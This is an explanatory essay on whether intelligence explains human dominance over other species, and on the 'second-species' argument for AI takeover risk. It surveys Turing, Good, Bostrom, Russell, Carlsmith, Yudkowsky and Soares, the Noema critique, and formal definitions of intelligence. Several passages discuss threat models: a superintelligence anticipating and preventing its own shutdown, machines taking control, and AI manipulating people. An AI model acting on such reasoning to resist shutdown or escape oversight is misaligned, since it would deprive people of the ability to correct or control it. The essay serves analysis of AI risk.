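# Intelligence as a means to goals, and its part in human dominance over other species

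## The claim that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence

People clear forests, dam rivers, breed some animals by the billion and have hunted others to extinction. No other species deliberately controls its surroundings on anything like that scale. A common explanation is that humans are more intelligent than other animals. Since at least the 1950s, writers on computing have inferred from this that machines more intelligent than humans could end up in charge instead. The inference depends on what intelligence does for whoever has it. On one reading, greater intelligence leads more or less by itself to the disappearance of less intelligent rivals. On another, intelligence is a means by which an agent gets what it wants, and whether other species survive depends on what that agent wants and what it does in pursuing it.

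On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the field's top experts signed it. Four scientists objected in the magazine Noema: Blake Richards of McGill University, Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas, and Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar of the Université de Montréal. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* disputed a suggestion they found in many discussions of AI risk, that more intelligent species "naturally" cause the extinction of less intelligent ones. They accepted that humans have driven other species extinct, but wrote that "superior intelligence is not the key determinant in such events". They thought extinction by a superintelligent machine was possible but very unlikely.

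A Dartmouth undergraduate in mathematics and philosophy posted a reply on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many people who worry about advanced AI write. He said that he was no expert and that regular readers would find nothing new in the piece. He agreed with the four scientists that intelligence does not directly make other species go extinct. But he argued that it gives humans far better tools for reaching their goals than any other species has, and that those tools give humans dominance over the planet's ecosystems. Animals whose interests conflict with human goals are then in trouble, he argued, whether or not anyone wishes them harm.

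The two pieces contradict each other less than their tone suggests. The claim that intelligence does not generally decide extinctions covers the whole history of life, while the claim that intelligence gave humans their present power covers one species over roughly the last hundred thousand years, so both could be true. The remaining disagreement is over whether intelligence explains human dominance and, if it does, whether the same explanation applies to machines.

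### What the words mean

Writers on this subject use "intelligence" in two senses and sometimes shift between them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the word for a loose cluster of mental abilities, such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. Someone who learns a new city's bus routes within a week and can explain them to a visitor shows intelligence in this sense. Carlsmith expressly distinguishes it from broader notions such as "achieving objectives". Throughout, "intelligence" refers to these mental abilities by default.

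Those broader notions make up the achievement sense, in which intelligence is success at reaching goals across many environments, whatever the internal mechanism. Passengers judge a taxi driver in roughly this way, by whether she gets them there in any traffic and not by how she remembers the streets. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, comes close to this sense. It defines an intelligence as anything that predicts the world and steers it towards some outcome. Its examples have almost nothing in common internally. The stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate.

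Testing whether intelligence explains human dominance requires using "intelligence" in the ability sense, to mean abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. The claim that humans dominate other species because they have more of these abilities could turn out false, since hands, numbers or luck might explain their dominance instead. If "intelligence" means being good at reaching goals, the claim is close to a repetition, because dominating other species is largely a matter of getting one's way.

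Richards and colleagues also doubt that the ability sense of intelligence is sound. They argue that intelligence takes many forms and that measuring it by performance on a suite of tasks is too reductive. Carlsmith agrees that intelligence has many dimensions but thinks it can still be compared, just as a mansion can be better to live in than a shack even though houses differ in many ways. That seems right for people and mice, where one side is ahead on nearly everything that might matter. The argument is less helpful for a machine that is far ahead of people on some tasks and behind on others. A separate term, general intelligence, is therefore useful for mental ability that works across many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Stockfish has no general intelligence because it can only play chess.

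Capability is what an agent can bring about in the world, given its abilities, tools, resources and allies. The undergraduate's reply illustrates the difference between capability and intelligence with an unarmed human in a cage with a hungry lion. The human is more intelligent, but the lion will soon kill them. Carlsmith similarly concedes that in many places a chimpanzee would probably cope better than a lone person with no help and no education. A rifle and a village full of neighbours would change the outcome without making the person any more intelligent.

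A goal is an outcome that an agent acts to bring about. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, Alice likes pepperoni and hates pineapple, while Bob has the opposite taste, so a pineapple pizza is a failure for her and a success for him. We can't judge how competently either of them ordered without knowing what they wanted. A goal conflict arises when what one agent wants, or does to get it, harms another. For example, a farmer who drains a marsh to grow wheat harms the frogs living there, even though he doesn't hate them.

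Ecological dominance is a species' power to decide what happens to land, energy and other species, and it is measured by its effects. For example, a town that wants a car park where hedgehogs nest can build one, and the hedgehogs lose their nests. Some critics distrust the word "dominance". Richards and colleagues point out that biologists usually keep it for relations between individuals of one species, and that species form a web of mutual dependence with no top or bottom. The science columnist F. D. Flam (2025), in *Chimps can do something that AI can’t*, suspects that humans rank minds by instinct, as hierarchical primates who equate higher rank with dominance, and so find it natural to assume that anything more intelligent than them will dominate them. These are fair warnings against seeing nature as a ladder, but they do not change the effects humans have on other species.

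A species is extinct when its last member has died. Grizzly bears once lived around Los Angeles and are now gone from California, but they are not extinct, because they survive elsewhere. A species can also lose control over its future and still exist, as chimpanzees have. Arguments about AI often don't distinguish extinction from loss of control, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

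A superintelligence is a hypothetical system much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because it outperforms people only at arithmetic. Richards and colleagues consider even the definition fraught, but for the sake of argument they assume a system "generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task", which is a slightly weaker requirement.

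### The second-species argument

*Second species argument for AI x-risk*, from AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about the future of AI, presents the argument that humans control the world, including the fate of other animals, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.) According to the argument, if another "species" appears with abilities superior to ours, humans will lose control over the future and most of its potential value will be lost, and AI will be such a species.

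This short version omits two premises. It needs one about goals, because superior abilities do not determine what the newcomers will want. It also needs one saying that superior abilities lead to control, which is not obvious when the other side already owns the power stations. With these added, the argument has five premises.

1. Humans are ecologically dominant: when people and other animals need the same land, human wishes tend to prevail. Records of land use and of extinctions bear on this premise.
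2. The main cause of that dominance is human intelligence. Fossils and brain sizes bear on it, and so do experiments that compare apes with children and work on how groups of people accumulate technique.
3. AI systems will exceed humans in the abilities that matter for control. The evidence here is the measured performance of AI systems.
4. Agents with superior abilities could turn them into control over humans, even though humans start with the resources. Theory bears on this, along with studies of whether the most intelligent people gain the most power and the record of what AI systems have managed to do outside their intended limits.
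5. Some of these systems would have goals that conflict with human ones, and humans would fail to correct them in time. This is partly a matter of theory and partly of how AI systems behave in tests and in use.

If all five hold, humans lose control over their future, and whether they survive depends on what the systems want.

Most of the published objections target the claim that intelligence caused human dominance. AI Impacts lists the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it is unclear that they have dominated moths in any sense. Carlsmith has the same worry about chimpanzees, which are far cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. A forum post, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, whose writer claims no expertise, objects that the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a sample of one. It adds that the pattern does not hold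 between chimpanzees and the lions and leopards they live alongside, which are presumably less intelligent. Chimpanzees do not remake the landscape to suit themselves, and the big cats kill them fairly often.

These cases refute the idea that each increase in intelligence brings an increase in control. They are consistent with a threshold past which some ability lets a species control its surroundings, and which only humans have crossed. The forum post reaches the same conclusion. But a threshold weakens the inference from human dominance to machine dominance, because being more intelligent than humans may or may not involve crossing another threshold, which the post calls an open question.

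AI Impacts lists two more objections. The first is that human dominance comes from culture, the knowledge that people communicate and store, rather than from individual minds. The second is that "cognitive abilities" is a very broad term. Calculators outperform people at arithmetic without dominating them, so anyone making the argument needs to specify which abilities count. Richards and colleagues object to the premise about control, arguing that AI systems cannot at present maintain themselves without human inputs. Carlsmith's main reservation, which concerns goals, is that humans will shape many aspects of the machines they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. He leaves open whether this control will be good enough.

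### How the comparison developed

The mathematician Alan Turing compared machines with rival species in 1951, when only a handful of computers existed. His lecture *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), first broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May, mainly defended the view that one can reasonably describe digital computers as brains. Near the end, he asked why people dislike this idea. He said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than we do, and that even if people kept it subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel humbled as a species. He compared this to the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us, which nobody worries about because pigs and rats have not been getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer, though he placed it only within the next thousand years. Turing thus added the idea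 that another kind of mind could take the human position.

Turing (1951) went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC discussion programme The '51 Society. He supposed that machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. He credited the idea to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *Irony with a Point* quotes the passage at length. The passage is a poor basis for a literal forecast, since it also jokes that intellectuals who fear for their jobs would find plenty to do trying to understand the machines.

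Turing did not explain in detail how a large gap between machine and human intelligence would open, but his wartime colleague, the statistician I. J. Good, did. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good was hopeful about this. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good also wrote that the machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to explain how people can control it. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who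 quote this line tend to drop the condition. Barrat also found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

Yudkowsky's essay "The Power of Intelligence" attributed human power over the rest of nature to the human brain. By 2017 he was using the comparison between humans and chimpanzees to rebut arguments by the AI researcher François Chollet. Unlike Turing's use of the comparison, this rebuttal depends on it being evidence about what greater intelligence can do.

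The philosopher Nick Bostrom added physical reasons to expect a wide gap. His *Superintelligence* (2014), as Carlsmith summarises it, contrasts neurons, which fire at most hundreds of times a second, with processors that run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. This is a comparison of speed, not intelligence, so it establishes only that a machine need not share the brain's limits. Turing had mentioned cutting the power as one way people might keep machines subservient. In 2015 Bostrom argued that an agent's intelligence would help it prevent this. He asked why chimpanzees had not switched off humanity, and answered, in a passage AI Impacts quotes, that humans are "an intelligent adversary" who anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would do this better.

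In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the comparison its best-known name, the gorilla problem. He uses it for the question of whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines of substantially greater intelligence. Gorillas still exist, but their survival depends heavily on what people decide to do with forests. Because Russell's question is about control, a future in which humans depended on machines in the same way would count as a failure even if nobody died. The argument therefore requires weaker assumptions than a prediction of extinction does, but it still requires that intelligence be the reason gorillas are in that position.

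Richard Ngo's 2020 version is more careful about both abilities and goals. He wrote that AIs will become more capable than humans at the types of task that humans use to maintain control, and that if they "don't want to obey us", humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. He thus specifies which abilities matter, instead of speaking vaguely of cognitive superiority, and makes the danger conditional on what the AIs want. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had earlier made goal conflict central in a different way, writing that if two species want something that only one can have, they are going to have conflict.

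Carlsmith gave the comparison a minor role. He called it "suggestive, but far from airtight" and based his case on a separate argument in six premises, about systems that plan, understand the uses of power and have reason to seek it because power helps with almost any objective. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he put it above 10 percent. In 2024 he still liked the species comparison as an intuition pump. Keeping the two arguments separate seems reasonable, since someone who entirely rejects the comparison with chimpanzees still has to answer the six premises.

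Yudkowsky and Soares again give the claim a central place. The first chapter of their 2025 book is titled "Humanity's Special Power", and according to *Resources for Chapter 1* it also discusses whether machines can become smarter than humans and whether intelligence has a practical ceiling. Their supplement also firmly separates skill from goals. Two minds that predict well will tend to agree, because their predictions are checked against the same reality, but two equally skilled generals can fight for opposite sides. Making a machine more competent therefore does not by itself make it pursue what humans want. A drawback is that their definition of intelligence is close to the achievement sense. Anyone who uses it to compare humans with chimpanzees still has to explain which abilities let humans steer outcomes, and whether those abilities belong to individuals or to what people have learned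 from one another.

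## Theory: how intelligence helps an agent reach its goals

Suppose a herd is drinking at one of four waterholes, each out of sight of the others, and a hunter has time to visit only one before dark. If he knows nothing about the herd's habits, his chance of finding it is 25 percent wherever he goes. A second hunter can read tracks and picks the right waterhole 70 percent of the time. Both hunters want meat, walk at the same speed and carry the same kind of spear, so the difference of 45 percentage points comes entirely from what the second hunter works out before setting off.

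Unlike the guesser, the tracker predicts what she would find at each waterhole and uses those predictions to choose between them. Neither step helps without the other. A tracker who read the signs perfectly but always walked north out of habit would find the herd a quarter of the time, the same as the guesser.

A third ability, learning from failure, matters if there is time for a second visit. This example assumes that the herd stays where it is and that, when the tracker is wrong, the herd is equally likely to be at any of the other three waterholes. The guesser rules out the empty waterhole, which raises his chance of finding the herd within two visits to 0.5. The tracker's chance rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8, because on the 30 percent of days when she misreads the tracks, she has a one-in-three chance of picking correctly among the remaining waterholes. If she learned nothing from the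 first visit, she would read the tracks the same way, go back to the same empty waterhole and stay at 0.7.

The second visit also narrows the gap between the hunters' chances from 0.45 to 0.3. With three visits their chances of finding the herd are 0.9 and 0.75, and with four both are certain to find it. Intelligence helps most when an agent can make only a few attempts or when each attempt uses a lot of resources. When attempts are plentiful and use few resources, blind trial and error can do very well, which is how natural selection produced wings.

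Planning means accepting something worse now for something better later. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a simple game. On each turn, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide either rests, for a small reward, or climbs, for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and gets sixteen times the reward for resting on that turn. All rewards halve with each turn. Resting for the first two turns earns 1/32 + 1/64, or 3/64. Climbing and then sliding earns 0 + 1/4, or 16/64. An agent that considers only the next reward will keep resting, while one that looks two turns ahead earns more than five times as much. A farmer makes the same kind of choice when she sows grain she could have eaten.

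Tools make new actions possible. If hunters build a thorn fence around three of the four waterholes, the herd has to drink at the fourth, and the hunters can find it without tracking. They still need all the other abilities to make the fence work. They have to predict that thirsty animals will go around it, give up several days' hunting to build it, and mend the gap through which the first herd escaped. Once the fence is built, people who could never have thought of it can use it too.

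### Prediction and steering

All these steps fall under the two kinds of work in Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence, predicting the world and steering it. They argue that prediction has an objective standard. Suppose a forecaster is 80 percent sure that the sky is blue and 20 percent sure that it is grey. If her score is the probability she gave to the true answer, she averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 by reporting honestly and 0.8 by claiming to be 100 percent sure of blue, so the rule encourages overconfidence. (They give 0.64 for honesty because they leave out the 20 percent case, but the conclusion stands.) Scoring her by the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive, because she then receives an infinite penalty if she claims to be 100 percent sure and is wrong.

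Steering has no comparable standard for judging the destination, because intelligence alone doesn't give an agent goals. Intelligence is a means in the sense that agents with very different goals can use the same skill to reach them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in a footnote that you can teach someone to drive without knowing where they will want to go.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of their book, criticizes the definition for merging understanding with acting. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but can't clear it. The reviewer argues that to steer, a system also needs feedback, memory, persistent goals and some way of acting on the world. If the definition of intelligence includes steering, every sufficiently intelligent system counts as a world-shaping agent, without anyone having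 to show that any real system is one.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good prediction requires some steering. To predict how a new material behaves, a physicist has to design an experiment, and she may find while building it that she needs stronger magnets. Reason's reviewer replies that this shows only that a system that can't act will fail to make certain predictions. A weather model that can run experiments will be more accurate than one that can't, but it still won't control the weather.

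The reviewer seems right that skill at prediction doesn't establish that a system steers. Anyone who claims that a system steers has to look at what it is connected to and what it does. The objection is weaker against the claim about humans, because humans plainly both predict and steer.

The review also points out that markets predict and steer. Prices reflect expected shortages and move resources towards the uses people value most, no individual controls the process, and the result has been prosperity rather than catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares use the stock market as an example of a good predictor, so they can hardly say that markets don't count. Markets do show that a powerful system for predicting and steering need not be a disaster for people. But they run on what people will pay for, which gives people a large say in where resources go. Frogs have no money, so when the price of wheat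 rises, the market steers towards draining their marsh. Markets therefore support the view that the outcome depends on what a system steers towards, and they give no reason to expect that a system steering towards something else would be as good for us.

### When better prediction is worth nothing

The unarmed man in the lion's cage could shout, climb the bars, lie still or fight. If each option gives him a 1 percent chance of surviving, whatever the lion is about to do, then no option is better than another. If he learned exactly when the lion would spring, his chance would still be 1 percent.

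Prediction is useless to the man in the cage because nothing he could find out would make one of his actions better than another. Equal odds alone do not make prediction useless. The four waterholes also had equal odds before anyone looked at the ground, but the hunter could learn from the tracks which one was the best choice that evening.

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, makes this exact. Dominitz and Manski (2025) set out the standard framework in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. An agent has a set of available actions and a set of possible states of the world, one of which is true. A welfare function w(c, s) gives the value of taking action c in state s. For the hunters, the actions are visiting each of the four waterholes, the states are the herd being at each of them, and w is 1 if the hunters choose the waterhole where the herd is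 and 0 otherwise. An action is dominated if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, and nearly everyone agrees that an agent should discard dominated actions. Discarding them doesn't help the hunters, because each waterhole is the best choice in one of the states. A common next step is to give each state a probability and take the action with the highest expected welfare, which is the average of w weighted by those probabilities.

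The value of a piece of information is then the difference between choosing after seeing it and choosing without it:

value = Σ_y P(y) × max_c E[w(c, s) | y] − max_c E[w(c, s)]

In this formula, y is something the agent might observe, such as tracks leading east, and P(y) is the probability of observing it. E[w(c, s) | y] is the expected welfare of action c once the agent has seen y, and "max" picks out the best action. The value is 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45 for the tracker and 0.01 − 0.01 = 0 for the man in the cage. Free information never lowers an agent's expected welfare, because the agent can always ignore it. The value is zero if the same action would be best whatever the agent saw.

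Accurate information often fails this test. Suppose the herd spends 80 percent of its evenings at the north waterhole and divides the rest equally among the other three, while the tracker is as accurate as before. If the tracks point east one evening, her confidence in the north waterhole should fall from 80 percent to about 57 percent, with the east at 33 percent. She has learned a good deal, but she should still walk north. She should also walk north if the tracks point to either of the other two waterholes. A hunter who can't read tracks but knows that the herd prefers the north waterhole will do just as well. In a familiar and stable environment, an animal that relies on habit or instinct can do as well as a much more intelligent competitor.

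This calculation assumes that getting information uses no resources and that the world does not react to what the agent does. In real life, both assumptions are often false. A brain uses food whether or not its conclusions are useful, and a herd that hunters keep attacking at the north waterhole may stop drinking there.

The place of intelligence in this framework is less obvious. Dominitz and Manski identify it with the ability to draw up a realistic list of possible states. They don't equate it with computing power, because an abacus or a computer is just a device that people use. A hunter's list is too short if the hunter is certain without evidence that the herd is in the north, and too long if it ignores credible knowledge by including the possibility that all four waterholes vanished overnight. They admit that this moves the vagueness from "intelligent" to "realistic". They also seem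 too quick to set speed aside, since a tracker who finishes interpreting the signs after dark is too late to catch the animal.

### Measuring success across many environments

The waterholes are one environment, and a person or animal that does well there may fail elsewhere. Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence for any agent whatever by combining its results in all environments into a single number. They started from intelligence in the achievement sense and turned it into this formula:

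Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

π is the agent, treated as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, possibly at random. μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the next observation and reward. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and the definition includes only environments where this total can't exceed 1. Σ_μ is the sum over every such environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Υ, a capital upsilon, is the agent's score.

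The remaining part, 2^(−K(μ)), sets how much each environment counts. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits counts for 1/1024 and one that needs 20 counts for about a millionth. This weighting is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 gives 10. Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, and they take our preference for 10 as a sign that using Occam's razor is part of being intelligent.

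The formula ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that records which actions have paid off scores higher. Legg and Hutter are unsure where a human would rank. The measure is also hard to apply because no program can calculate K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but warned that turning the definition into a usable test was not straightforward.

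A more serious objection concerns the reference machine, the idealised computer whose programs K measures. A description that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change which of two agents scored higher, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that any rule a computer can follow, including "do nothing", scores almost the maximum on some reference machine.

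They choose a machine whose shortest programs describe a world that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. That world gets most of the weight, so doing nothing is close to the best policy. They do the opposite to AIXI, the theoretical agent with the top score on the original machine. They give most of the weight to a world where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward, so AIXI's score is close to zero.

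Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. A rule that the chosen machine must be easy to simulate on some standard machine would still require someone to choose the standard. Occam's razor does not solve the problem either. Dominitz and Manski say they know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones, and they point out that people differ enormously over what "simple" means.

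The problem is worse for acting than for predicting. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a change of machine causes an ideal predictor to make only a fixed number of extra mistakes, but that AIXI has no such limit. A predictor finds out each time whether it was right, while an agent sees only the results of what it did. If the agent starts out convinced that every path but one leads to disaster, it may never try another path and discover its mistake.

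Comparing species by their success across environments means little until someone specifies which environments count. Legg and Hutter note that if survival or number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. The argument about human dominance does not need a universal scale, because it concerns only contests on Earth over land, energy and the fate of other species. The relevant comparison is how agents do in those contests, which is narrower than Υ and does not explain why some agents win.

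### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence differently, as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they weren't told about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

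Suppose two trackers both find the herd 70 percent of the time. One has hunted in the valley for thirty years, and the other arrived last week knowing nothing about the local animals. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's definition the newcomer is far more intelligent because she gained that skill from much less experience. He regards skill as merely the output of intelligence, and warns that developers can give a system any level of skill at a known task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data.

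Chollet explicitly disagrees with Legg and Hutter about a universal scale of intelligence. He argues that human abilities are general only in the limited way that human bodies are. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but can't live on Venus. People are good at finding a short route through every point on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. Chollet concludes that we should measure general intelligence against human tasks and treat it as a matter of degree. He sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't learn more efficiently than people or over a wider range of tasks.

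*On the Measure of Intelligence* does not claim that its definition is the only correct one. A later commentary written as a dialogue, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we mean by the word. The definition is useful here because it separates intelligence from success in reaching goals. A fast learner on her first day in the valley may hunt less successfully than a veteran. Her ability to learn helps more when the herd changes its habits or the hunters move to new country, so on this definition intelligence should matter most to species that keep meeting unfamiliar problems.

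### Whether the claim is true by definition

Intelligence in the achievement sense helps an agent reach its goals by definition, and Legg and Hutter accept this. One objection is that a gigantic table of stored answers could score well with no real thought. Legg and Hutter reply that an agent with a very high Υ operates successfully in many environments "by definition", and that they don't care how it does so. That is reasonable for engineers who want powerful machines, but Υ can't then explain why an agent succeeds, because it is a measure of that success.

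If intelligence means a set of mental abilities, the same statement is an empirical claim and might be false. In a footnote, Carlsmith invites readers who dislike the word "intelligence" to replace it with his list of mental abilities, which helps keep the two senses apart. With that replacement, evidence could still refute the claim that intelligence made humans dominant.

Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, accuses writers on AI of switching between the two senses of intelligence. He calls this a kind of motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes an ambitious claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged. Here the safe claim is that an agent better at achieving goals will achieve more of them, and the ambitious claim is that a machine with greater mental abilities will therefore be better at achieving goals of every kind. To show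 the difference, Vinding imagines that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars would go no faster, and they would have no more energy and no better engines than the day before.

Vinding's warning about the slide is right, and it applies to the second-species argument whenever someone defines superintelligence as superior achievement and then infers that it would win. His example of people with an IQ of 200 proves less. They would start with existing engines, but what matters is what they would have built after twenty years, and Vinding accepts that they might improve their technology faster. His case for a modest effect depends on physical limits to that improvement.

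Theory partly supports the ability-sense claim. The waterhole calculation shows that better prediction raises the chance of success when the available actions have different results, the evidence helps to tell them apart, and there are too few attempts to try everything. This result doesn't depend on defining intelligence as success. But the calculation doesn't show how often real animals, people or machines are in such a situation, or how large the benefit is after accounting for the resources the brain uses.

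Intelligence does not guarantee success in any particular case. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?". The player keeps the note if he answers yes and loses it if he answers no. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has noticed the pattern and answers yes, and the stranger shoots him, as he had planned from the start. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might have answered no and lived. Answering yes was still the better choice given what the player knew. A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence of how intelligent a person or species is.

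### What thinking cannot supply

An agent can't answer some questions from the data it has, however well it reasons. Dominitz and Manski give the example of the US government's household survey, which had a response rate of 67.1 percent in July 2025. Suppose 60 percent of those who responded had answered yes to some question. With no information about the others, the true figure could be anywhere from 40 percent, if they would all have said no, to 73 percent, if they would all have said yes. Surveying ten times as many people at the same response rate wouldn't narrow that range. Narrowing it would take a different kind of data, such as tax records, or an assumption about the people who didn't respond.

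The problem is more fundamental in medicine, because nobody can observe how a patient who took one drug would have done on another. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that AI systems based on the current approach to machine learning will handle such gaps better than people do. But this limit applies to inference from a fixed set of data, and an intelligent agent may also be better at realising that the tax records exist and obtaining them.

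Faster thinking doesn't shorten the time an experiment takes to run. Suppose a project involves one year of thinking and four years of waiting for trees to grow. Thinking a thousand times faster cuts the total from five years to slightly more than four. A better scientist might also shorten the wait somewhat by running several trials side by side, or by finding a trait in the seedlings that predicts how the adult trees will turn out. But there is a limit to how much time intelligence can save this way, and some results, such as how a drug affects people over thirty years, may have no early sign.

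Physical resources impose another limit. Vinding says that most of our engines and power technology already run at between 15 and 40 percent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows. If so, the most efficient of them can improve by a factor of at most about 2.5, and the least efficient by just under 7. Building more of them also takes energy and materials. He adds that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth declined slightly, which suggests that a lack of computing power was not what held the economy back.

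These are good reasons to doubt that a very intelligent machine could transform the physical world overnight, but weaker reasons to think that the gains from intelligence are limited in general. Much of what people have gained by thinking has come from doing something new, such as building the thorn fence, rather than from making an existing tool like the spear more efficient. The evidence about computing also concerns arithmetic, which is a small part of the mental abilities at issue.

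Chaotic systems limit prediction because tiny errors in measuring their starting point grow rapidly. If the error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about ten days, and another ten days would need another factor of a thousand. Legg and Hutter point out that chaotic systems can be extremely difficult to compute but are not incomputable in principle. Forecasters, however, never have perfect measurements. Reason's reviewer raises the related problem of computational irreducibility, where predicting what a system will do takes about as much work as letting it run, because there is no shortcut. The reviewer thinks that markets, societies and ecosystems are all like this, and that a superintelligence trying to steer civilisation would face the same uncertainties as human planners.

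That may well be true, but steering often needs less foresight than the objection assumes. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees through weather that nobody forecast, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. An agent can also win a contest without perfect foresight. The tracker misreads the signs on three days out of ten and still finds the herd far more often than the guesser does. A shared limit removes her advantage only when both hunters are already close to it. Noughts and crosses has such a limit, since any careful adult can force a draw against a perfect player. In war, business and politics, nobody knows how far the best human players are from the limit.

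## Theory: when greater capability ends in extinction, and when it does not

An agent can be far better than its neighbours at getting what it wants and still leave them alone. Arguments about AI and extinction often fail to distinguish three claims about the effects of such an advantage. The extermination claim is that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. The history claim is that intelligence has determined most extinctions since life began. The mercy claim is that a large enough advantage in intelligence leaves others at the mercy of the agent that has it, so that their survival depends on its goals.

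A gardener has that kind of advantage over the snails in her garden. She might poison them, ignore them or carry them to the compost heap. All three would fit the mercy claim, because the snails' fate depends on what she wants, but only poisoning them would fit the extermination claim.

The claims also need different evidence. Evidence that more and less intelligent species routinely live side by side would weaken the extermination claim. Testing the history claim requires examining what caused past extinctions. The mercy claim can be tested only where the gap in intelligence is very large, and the only clear example in nature is the gap between humans and other species.

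### The argument in Noema

Richards and colleagues argued mainly against the extermination claim. They know of no case in which a species other than humans caused the extinction of a less intelligent one, but they think the reverse has happened many times. Their example is from the Late Devonian, about 372 million years ago, when plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. They say this helped cause a mass extinction that wiped out three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

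They write that most extinctions follow from changes in the environment. When one species does drive another extinct, it does so by competing with it for resources, hunting or consuming too much of it, or altering the climate or habitat until the other can't live there. None of this requires a battle for supremacy. They add that natural selection is very likely to produce cooperation between species, and that we may see evolution as selfish competition because of our own history as primates.

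In their view, AI cannot currently cause extinction by any of these routes. AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, chips and networks. It can't physically hunt anyone. An AI in control of nuclear or biological weapons could kill enormous numbers of people, but governments would first have to build weapons that fire without human approval, and those would be dangerous even if a fairly stupid machine controlled them. As for the environment, AI's carbon emissions are tiny compared with those of construction and transport, and people decide how many data centres to build.

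The argument depends mostly on the point about resources. A superintelligence would presumably notice that it needed people as much as people need the plants that make their oxygen, so Richards and colleagues expect mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides. They concede that an AI might decide humans were superfluous if machines ran the whole supply chain, from mines and shipping to power plants, chip factories and data centres. But they expect such an economy to be a long way off, since robots improve more slowly than software, and they treat each major step towards it as a checkpoint where people could intervene. To counter an AI that manipulates people into doing its work, they recommend training people and building software to catch the attempts, as companies do with fraudulent emails.

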